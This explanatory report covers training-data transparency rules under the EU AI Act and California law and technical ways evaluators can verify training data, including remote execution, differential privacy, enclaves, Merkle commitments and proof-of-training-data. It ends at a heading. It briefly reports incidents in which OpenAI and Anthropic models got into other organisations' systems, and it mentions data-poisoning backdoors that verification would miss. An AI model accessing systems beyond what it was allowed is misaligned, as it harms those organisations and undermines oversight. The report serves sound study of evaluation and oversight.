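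The definition of a "large" public dataset also lets developers leave a good deal undisclosed. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of its type used for training. If a developer used 15 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 450 billion tokens. Books3, the pirated collection that led authors to sue Meta, holds nearly 200,000 books. At 100,000 words each, that is about 20 billion words, or roughly 27 billion tokens, so the developer could train on all of Books3 and describe it only in general terms.

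The Commission wanted the summary to help people, especially copyright owners, exercise their legal rights. It also hoped researchers would use the summary to study a model's limitations and risks, but the form covers little that a safety evaluator needs. Developers have to describe how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but they don't have to describe how they filtered out text about hazardous biology, because most of it is legal.

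The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce it from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the duty began. These summaries can omit information that no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided the developer explains why. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check that a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular works are in the data.

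### How well developers comply

The most thorough test of these summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), a study supported by Mozilla. The study divided the form into 242 checks. An answer earned one point if it was sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and nothing otherwise. Important questions had more weight, so a developer lost more points for failing to describe its data sources than for skipping an optional comment.

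They then averaged the results into two scores and converted these into letter grades. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find the document and understand it. One researcher marked each summary and a second reviewed the marks.

In January 2026, researchers could find only five documents to grade, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The highest scores went to the document for Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The lowest went to the one for Microsoft's Phi-4, with 33 and 25 percent. Asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft hadn't labelled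 the document as the summary the law requires, so it may not have meant it as one.

At that point, the largest developers still described their data much as they had before the law. OpenAI and Google described their training data very briefly in the documents released with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

Many more summaries appeared once enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in early August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The tracker also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but didn't have one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That list is preliminary, and some of those models may not need their own summary because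 they are versions of a model that already has one.

The largest developers now publish summaries, but most of them get mediocre grades:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
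| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

In August, the lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although developers are explicitly asked to do so on the form. Most said they used well-known collections like Common Crawl but didn't give the version. Each version covers a different period, so a publisher can't tell whether its pages were included. The lab also noticed that xAI didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material in its summary for Grok.

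A good grade doesn't prove that a summary is true, because the researchers couldn't compare it with the training data. Good grades were also easier for some developers to get. Bria AI, which makes image generators, did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the form asks very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses the comparison of public data summaries with nutrition labels. That comparison is weakest on verification, because anyone can have a cereal tested in a laboratory, but only the developer can check a summary of a private corpus.

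### What the AI Office can ask for in private

The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed, unpublished records of where the training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources. The AI Office can ask for these records and must keep trade secrets in them confidential. The records should contain much of what the public form omits, probably including any filter for hazardous biology. Open models are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls "systemic risk".

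Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been able to demand further information, access models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so an outside evaluator could examine a model without the developer's invitation. The Act's article on evaluations mentions access to the model and its source code, but not to the training data. The AI Office would have to request the data under its general power to demand information, and a developer could object that it wasn't necessary.

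The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

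In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests concerned incidents over the summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents. There is no public sign that the AI Office has asked to inspect anyone's training data.

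### Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but leaves the details to a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the law and find another way to convince the AI Office that it has.

The code's safety chapter is the only one of these rules that specifically mentions showing training data to evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. The institute lists "relevant training data" as an example of this information, along with test sets and past results.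 Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, the developer can't store or analyse what evaluators type into the model without their permission.

A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The second exemption could matter a lot because there are so few qualified evaluators.

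The code also leaves room to argue about which data is "relevant". For a test of hacking ability, a developer could reasonably say that the practice hacking tasks in its training data are relevant but the web pages aren't. But it could also claim that a written summary is enough, and the evaluator would have trouble disputing that without having seen the data.

Charnock and colleagues make a similar complaint about the code's requirement for "appropriate" access. The code allows this to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, but defines none of them. They suggest three levels of access to match. At the lowest, the evaluator gets black-box access and minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update. At the highest, which might suit a model with a large jump in abilities, the evaluator can examine the model's internals and gets comprehensive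 information about it. Their reading doesn't bind the AI Office.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the code in 2025. xAI signed the safety chapter, which contains the duties towards evaluators, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign.

There is little evidence that signing has led any developer to show evaluators its training data. The Future of Life Institute collected what companies said about outside testing of their main 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI gave evaluators versions without safety training for two to three weeks, and Google gave them three to five weeks of black-box access with the safety filters turned off. None of the companies mentioned training data. Those tests took place before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, so they reflect past practice more than current practice. Anthropic's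 newer arrangements give evaluators much deeper access, but the company hasn't said whether that includes training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. The summary must address twelve topics, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, whether any of the data is under copyright or contains personal information, how the developer cleaned it, and when the developer first used it.

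Unlike the EU form, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. It exempts systems whose only purpose is security, systems for operating aircraft, and systems built for national defence and available only to the federal government. It also has no exception for individuals' privacy, but one is hardly necessary, because a developer can say that its data contains personal information without revealing any.

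In practice, developers have protected their secrets by disclosing very little. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's first disclosures used only general descriptions. The law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary has to be. It also sets no penalty, so the state's attorney general would probably have to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices.

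xAI sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It called AB 2013 "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company makes three constitutional arguments:

- The law takes its property without compensation, because publishing a trade secret destroys its value.
- The law forces xAI to speak, which violates its right to free speech.
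- The law is too vague for a developer to know how much detail it requires.

On March 4, 2026, a federal court in California refused to suspend the law while the case continues. It found that xAI was unlikely to win its property argument "based on the Complaint as pled", as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the order. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but required xAI to identify its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from common knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI hadn't even claimed that its methods for cleaning data were distinctive. Courts routinely let companies file secrets under seal, so xAI could have been more specific without revealing its secrets to competitors.

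The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The court instead treated the summaries as commercial speech, so California only had to show that the law advances a substantial interest, such as helping consumers compare products, without restricting much more speech than necessary.

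xAI's arguments about vagueness and secrecy pull against each other. If the law doesn't say how much detail it wants, xAI can choose a level that gives nothing important away, as its competitors seem to have done. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* makes a related point: since OpenAI and Anthropic complied without going to court, xAI has to explain why its situation is different. xAI has also published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, although the European form leaves out some things that California asks for, such as the purpose of each dataset.

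Mondaq thinks AB 2013's retroactive reach is worth watching, because developers that built systems before the law existed had no warning that they would have to describe the data. Monsanto's claim also depended on the legal promises in force when the company handed over its studies. But California never promised to keep xAI's data secret. The lack of warning would also help xAI only with its earliest models, because it released its first chatbot in November 2023 and the governor signed the law in September 2024.

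xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling later in the year. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting greater transparency, argues that people need such information to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The outcome could affect other laws, since Goodwin's *xAI Challenges California's Training Data* (2026) expects developers to use similar arguments against other states that require disclosure.

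### SB 53 and its redactions

California's other AI transparency law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026, but it covers safety and doesn't require developers to describe their training data. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a powerful new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of models used inside the company, and those summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

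A developer can redact the published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information, and keep the full version for five years. The privacy of people in the data isn't a listed reason, but a developer could redact personal information to comply with privacy laws. Fear of being sued isn't a permitted reason, so a developer that wanted to hide its use of pirated books would have to claim that this information was a trade secret.

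SB 53 lets developers redact their own disclosures without outside approval, and it gives evaluators no right to see the unredacted versions. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but might not suspect one without knowing what the developer removed.

A bill in the US Congress would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for the most powerful models, and the department could demand a model's training data, code and weights. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Federal officials who saw the data would face the same criminal penalties for leaking trade secrets as bank examiners do.

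### Access for approved researchers

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, has a system that could be adapted for AI evaluators. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to the internal data of very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must be about systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

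A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds her work, and show that she can keep the data secure and protect the people in it. She must also explain why she needs that particular data and promise to publish her results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access, for instance through a secure computing environment.

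The platform has 15 days to object that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to give the researcher what she needs, and the regulator decides. A developer negotiating with an evaluator today can refuse a request without suggesting an alternative.

This system opened for applications only in October 2025, so it has a short record. The Commission has enforced an older part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

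Article 40 doesn't give anyone a general right to inspect AI models' training data. The law's preamble says regulators might request training data, but in connection with the systems that recommend posts, moderate content and choose advertisements. The EU would probably have to amend the AI Act to use the same approach for chatbots and AI agents.

### Which concerns each approach meets

The EU summary and AB 2013, confidential disclosure to a regulator, and access for approved researchers each deal with different worries:

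| Concern | Published summary | Regulator's confidential access | Approved researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Met, since it describes people's data without showing it | Partly met, since officials could still read personal data | Partly met, through conditions on handling it |
| Security | Mostly met, if it describes hazardous material only in general terms | Depends on the regulator's own security | Depends on where the researcher works with the data |
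| Trade secrets | Met in the EU by leaving things out, and in California by vague answers | Mostly met, since officials have a duty of secrecy | Partly met, since the company can propose an alternative |
| Lawsuits | Not met | Partly met, since the public doesn't see the data but the regulator can impose fines | Hardly met, since researchers must publish their results |

A published summary deals well with the three reasons developers usually give for withholding training data, but only by leaving out most of what an evaluator needs. It also increases developers' fear of lawsuits, because the EU designed its summary partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights. That fear may explain why developers answer the questions about sources so poorly, since a list of crawled websites would be much more useful to a newspaper's lawyers than to a competitor.

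Giving a regulator confidential access is better suited to safety questions. A regulator could learn how much hazardous biology material a filter missed without telling competitors or the public, and it can fine a company that refuses to answer. The British committee that wanted METR's full assessment from Anthropic had no such power. But regulators need enough technical staff to know what to ask for, and the public has to trust them to act on what they find.

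Approved researchers would bring more expertise and a wider range of questions. Their duty to publish makes it harder for a regulator to ignore a problem, but developers would resist that duty most. A law for AI could let the regulator review a report for dangerous details and specific trade secrets before publication, without changing the researcher's conclusions. That would resemble Anthropic's agreement with METR, except that a public body, not the developer, would settle disputes about redactions.

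In the United States, a law requiring developers to give inspectors confidential access to data would also be easier to defend in court than one requiring publication. A developer that shows data to officials bound to confidentiality keeps its trade secret and doesn't have to say anything to the public. xAI's two main arguments against AB 2013 would therefore be much weaker against such a law.

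## Testing data without reading it

Inspectors with confidential access would still have to see some of the data, and any of them could leak it. The alternative is remote execution, in which the evaluator writes a program and the developer runs it on its own machines and returns only approved results. The evaluator can answer many questions about a corpus this way without anyone outside the company reading any of it, but needs a way to check that the program ran on the data used to train the model.

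### The OpenMined and EleutherAI demonstration

OpenMined and EleutherAI tried remote execution on a private dataset, using OpenMined's free software, PySyft. EleutherAI played the part of the developer. The evaluator wanted to know whether the data contained information about certain biological agents. The process had five steps:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but none of its contents.
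2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI read the program's code, and could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary of them, but no documents.

As stand-ins for dangerous pathogens, the project used three fairly harmless agents that researchers often work with: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The dataset had just over 200,000 documents from two public collections and a private one. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied the private collection, which contained a lot of material on the three agents.

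The program ranked documents by TF-IDF, an old method that gives rare words more weight. In its simplest form, a word's weight in a document is

(times the word appears in the document) × log(total documents / documents containing the word).

In a collection of 200,000 documents, a word found in only 20 gets a multiplier of about 9.2, while a word found in half of them gets 0.7. A document in which "subtilis" appears often therefore ranks high in a search for that word.

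| Agent | Recall | Precision | Approximate number of documents returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 57% | 21% | 60 |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 60 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* | 79% | 79% | 20 |

Precision is the share of the returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned. For RSV, the search returned about 60 documents (0.03 percent of 200,000). Precision was 11 percent, so about 7 of them were relevant. Recall was 60 percent, so there were about 11 relevant documents in total and the search missed about 4.

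An evaluator who saw only the number of matches would have thought there were five times as many documents about RSV as there were. The search for "subtilis" was more accurate, probably because people write the name in fewer ways. Many of the documents the searches missed were about products and laboratory reagents. A search by meaning might have found more of them, but the project didn't include one.

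OpenMined and EleutherAI only wanted a yes-or-no answer about whether the agents appeared in the data, and the search was good enough for that. A yes-or-no answer would be much less useful for a frontier developer's corpus, because almost any large crawl of the web mentions influenza. An evaluator would want to know how much hazardous biology had got past a filter, and the search's error rate would then be a serious problem. The RSV search wrongly returned about 53 of 200,000 documents. At the same rate, a corpus of ten billion documents would produce about 2.7 million false matches, far too many for the developer to inspect before releasing the results.

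The project could calculate precision and recall only because the relevant documents were known in advance. Nobody has a list of the relevant documents in a real corpus, so the two groups advise evaluators to measure the accuracy of their search on other data beforehand. They also suggest that a developer could release a small sample of documents so the evaluator can see what the search is getting wrong.

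The demonstration used a stand-in dataset and no frontier developer took part, so it shows only that the procedure works between two nonprofits that both wanted it to succeed. EleutherAI had no competitors to worry about and no commercial reason to refuse a query. At a large company, engineers and lawyers might have to approve each new search before it could run, whereas the newspapers' experts in OpenAI's inspection room could at least look at the data and adjust their searches as they went.

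### How approved answers can still leak

A reviewer would reject a program that returned whole documents, but would find it harder to notice that two harmless-looking programs reveal a secret when somebody compares their results.

Suppose an evaluator studying user logs asks how many users have discussed getting divorced, and the answer is 8,214. The evaluator then repeats the query without users from one small village, and the answer is 8,213, so exactly one user in the village has discussed divorce. If the evaluator knows that the local vet is the only person there who uses the product, they now know that she has discussed getting divorced. A minimum group size, like the one in Anthropic's log-summarising tool, wouldn't help, because both answers cover thousands of people. To catch this, the reviewer would have to compare every new query with all the earlier ones, including those from other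 evaluators.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding random noise to each answer. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular person's data. A method *M* of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

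In other words, no answer is much more likely with the person's data than without it. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy.

For a count of people, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, the average error is 2, so the evaluator might receive 8,216 and 8,211 instead of the true figures. The evaluator can learn very little about the vet from the difference of five. Any answer to one question is at most 1.65 times as likely with her data as without it. For the two answers together, the limit is about 2.7 times.

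The privacy loss adds up with each question, so a developer has to set a total budget and stop answering when evaluators have used it up. If a hundred questions share a total ε of 1, each gets 0.01 and the average error rises to 100.

This does little damage to large counts, but it can make small ones useless. Suppose an evaluator is looking for a handful of documents, like the seven relevant ones that the RSV search found, and each document concerns a different person:

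| ε for the question | Average error | Average error as a share of 8,214 | Chance that a corpus with no such documents seems to have 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.2% | 47% |

At the strictest privacy setting, the result is about as informative as a coin toss. However, the evaluator's ability to detect documents depends on how many there are, not on their share of the corpus. The 2,236 suspect links in LAION-5B were a tiny share of the dataset, but an average error of 100 in the count would hardly have hidden them.

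The noise also has to be larger if one person can affect a count more than once. If a user may have up to 50 chats in the logs, hiding that user's presence in a count of chats takes 50 times as much noise. Counting users instead of chats avoids this. Web pages have no such easy solution, because nobody knows how many pages mention a given person.

Differential privacy does almost nothing to protect trade secrets. If mathematics makes up 12 percent of a developer's data, adding or removing a few hundred documents leaves the figure at 12 percent. A developer that wanted to hide its data mixture would still have to refuse to answer questions about it. Adding noise also doesn't help when an evaluator needs to read the text itself, for example to find out whether a practice task rewards cheating.

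### Why evaluators hide their tests too

In the demonstration, EleutherAI read the evaluator's code before running it. That protects the developer, but an evaluator may have good reasons to keep the code private.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a problem of mutual privacy, in which an evaluator and a developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need to know about the training data, while the developer may need to check that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, which could mean watching the tests. The researchers argue that most proposals for secure evaluation protect only the developer.

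Evaluators hide test questions partly to keep them out of later models' training data. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set because they didn't want to send their fully private puzzles through a company's servers. Some developers offer not to store what a customer sends, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator can verify this. Tests on subjects such as hacking can also contain dangerous information.

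A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the speed and the position of the steering wheel, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

The search terms alone could reveal what an evaluator is looking for in the training data. A developer that saw a list of virology phrases could delete the matching documents from the copy it was about to search. The evaluator would then be told there were no matches, even though the model had already learned from those documents.

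The best argument for evaluators being open with developers is that developers can help. After an early evaluation by METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback, but think developers could provide most of the same help by giving evaluators more access and information. With mock data, for example, an evaluator can learn how to write a working search without revealing its purpose to the developer.

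One solution is a neutral intermediary that sees both the data and the tests. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

Secure hardware offers another way to test data without reading it. Some chips can set aside an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed record of exactly which software it has loaded. A remote user can check the attestation before sending the enclave anything secret.

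In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to test a model without revealing the model to the auditor or the tests to the developer. The developer sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test questions and code. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result, with an attestation linking that result to hashes of the model and the tests.

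The prototype ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU). The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the difference arose because the prototype's enclaves didn't work with GPUs, so it had to use ordinary processors.

Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that secure mode slowed a well-configured language model by only 1 to 3 percent. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that stands to benefit from the technology, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection works.

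Schnabl and colleagues' enclave held a model, but a similar one could hold a training corpus and a search program kept secret from the developer. Because the developer couldn't check whether the program leaked data, the enclave would have to enforce its own limits, such as returning only a few noisy counts. Alternatively, a neutral reviewer could read the code for the developer.

### Committing to a dataset

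Testing data without reading it doesn't help if the developer supplies the wrong data. The developer could delete the pirated books from a copy of its corpus, run the evaluator's program on that copy, and report the results truthfully. OpenMined and EleutherAI acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work.

A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for the developer to swap the data later. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset, like the file fingerprints that Thiel used to find abuse images, and gives it to the evaluator or a neutral party. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data, but if the developer later changes even one comma, the dataset will no longer match the hash.

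Developers can also commit to a corpus in a way that lets them reveal single documents. They hash each document, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that a document belongs to a committed corpus of ten billion, the developer has to supply only 34 short hashes, about a kilobyte of data. The evaluator can therefore choose documents at random after the commitment and be sure that the developer hasn't substituted less objectionable ones. The developer should add a random number to each document before hashing it, so that outsiders can't test guesses about what the corpus contains.

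Committing to a dataset takes little computation. At one gigabyte a second, a single computer could hash all 23.7 terabytes of Olmo 3's pretraining data in under seven hours. But a commitment proves only that the data hasn't changed since a certain date. The developer could have left out pirated books before committing, or trained the model on different data.

### Checking the training run

An evaluator can check parts of the training to see whether a model was trained on the committed data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a set of methods for this, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the evaluator the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The evaluator then tests whether the checkpoints fit the data.

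One test relies on temporary memorisation. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it hasn't seen, and the advantage then gradually fades. If the developer claims to have used a document between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model should be distinctly better at predicting it at the seventh than at the sixth.

The protocol also stops the developer from inventing a dataset to fit the checkpoints. The developer has to use a hash of the data to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing anything in the dataset produces a completely different order, which won't match the pattern of memorisation in the checkpoints.

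If something looks suspicious, the evaluator reruns that part of the training and compares the results.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and studied the memorisation effect in models with up to one billion. With a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests took 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns. The tests could detect when a developer had skipped even a small part of the data it claimed to have used.

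Secret additions were harder to detect. When the team added 5 percent extra text from GitHub to one of the 18 segments of training, the memorisation test did not detect it, because an evaluator can't test for documents it doesn't know about. However, the model's weights had changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and rerunning the segment revealed the addition.

Choi and colleagues say that their methods can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors that depend on a small amount of data. They would probably miss the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack. Rerunning randomly chosen segments of training wouldn't help much either. Ten random reruns have an 89 percent chance of including a tampered segment if the developer has tampered with 20 percent of them, but only a 1 percent chance if it has tampered with one in a thousand.

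The protocol has two other serious limitations. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't exist until the model produces it. It also requires the evaluator to see the data, weights and code, which developers are trying to avoid. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a mutually trusted data centre for rerunning parts of training.

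*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a more complete record. It takes a small fingerprint of the model's weights at every update and reruns randomly chosen updates during training. A change to just a few weights would show up in the fingerprint, so any change the fingerprint missed would have to affect many weights, which makes a rerun more likely to detect it. Training a model with two billion parameters this way took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory.

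Outsiders can use the resulting certificate to investigate whether the developer used a particular document. With the finished model's weights, they can detect undeclared data. If they also have the training data, they can detect a developer's false claim to have left a document out. Developers of closed models don't normally share the weights, so either check would require them to give an evaluator more access than usual.

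The certificate also depends on scrambled software that runs on the developer's own computer and signs the record. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter it. That is a big assumption, because researchers have broken many earlier attempts to hide secret keys inside software.

### Repeating a training run exactly

Reruns are not fully conclusive, because repeating the same training run doesn't give exactly the same result. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds down both times and gets 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. GPUs do huge numbers of additions at once, and different chips do them in different orders. An evaluator therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer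 could conceal a few documents without exceeding that tolerance.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences. They work for Gensyn, a company that builds software for checking AI training. Their software fixes the order of the additions, the random numbers and the sequence of the documents, so that different kinds of chip produce identical results down to the last bit. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters, then published all the pretraining data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anybody can rerun one step on an ordinary computer and see whether the result matches. One machine couldn't rerun all of the training, so the idea is for many volunteers to check different steps.

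If volunteers checked every step, they would detect any secret document used in training. Gensyn published everything, so nothing stayed private, but a closed developer could use the same software and let an evaluator rerun steps on the developer's own machines. Doing the arithmetic in a fixed order is somewhat slower, and checking every step means repeating all the training. An evaluator who checked only a sample would have the same 1 percent chance as before of finding a rare change, but any change found would be unmistakable.

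### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing the information. A developer using one would commit to its training data and its model, then prove to an evaluator that training on the data produced the model, without showing the evaluator either one.

ZkAudit, a system from 2024, adds a second step that would suit evaluators well. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data. For example, an evaluator could request a count of files that match known abuse images, with proof that the developer ran the count on the right dataset.

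The difficulty is the computing time, because the developer has to prove each arithmetic operation in the training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZkAudit needed 328 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and that another system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds for an image model with 10.1 million. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take about six months, even for Kaizen's model, which was a twelfth the size of the GPT-2 one.

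Proving a fine-tuning run takes less computation when the run changes only a small add-on and leaves the main model alone. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural place to start. A 2026 system called VeriLoRA proves it in 122 to 249 seconds per step, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026). At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days to prove. That might be acceptable for a small safety dataset, but the proof wouldn't cover the training that produced the main model. *ZKPROV* (2025) also focuses on fine-tuning and aims to prove that an answer came from a model fine-tuned on an approved dataset.

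Liang and colleagues made proofs practical for larger models by instead having the developer prove how well a finished model predicts test passages. The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the passages. The researchers estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up timings for the separate operations, so a complete system might be slower.

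Such a proof doesn't show what the developer trained the model on. It might provide a clue, since a model that predicts a passage unusually well may have memorised it. But a passage full of clichés can also be easy to predict.

### Training on secure hardware

Secure hardware makes most of this work unnecessary. If all of the training runs on chips in secure mode, the chips can sign a record of the program, the input data and the resulting weights. The evaluator can then check the signature without rerunning the training or seeing the data.

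Asad and Grunseid found that secure mode made each training step take 11 to 13 percent longer for models with 41 and 43 billion parameters on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. The slowdown was 24 percent when one of the models used a less precise number format that normally saves time. Almost all of the slowdown came from encrypting the data that the chips send each other.

Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine, but frontier developers train on thousands of chips spread across many. The slowdown would probably be greater with many machines, because secure mode blocks the fast direct route between chips in different machines.

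Developers with older chips could use a cheaper arrangement. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system in which a small secure processor keeps the official copy of the model and leaves the heavy calculations to ordinary GPUs. The processor repeats a random sample of the calculations to check them.

The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip and its maker. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks that have defeated this kind of protection. Cloud customers use enclaves to protect themselves from strangers, but here the developer might be the one cheating, and it may own the machines and have years to attack them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that determined governments could get around such hardware until much more research is done. A company hiding pirated books in its training data has fewer resources than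 a government, so the hardware might already be good enough for many ordinary evaluations.

### Showing that nothing was left out

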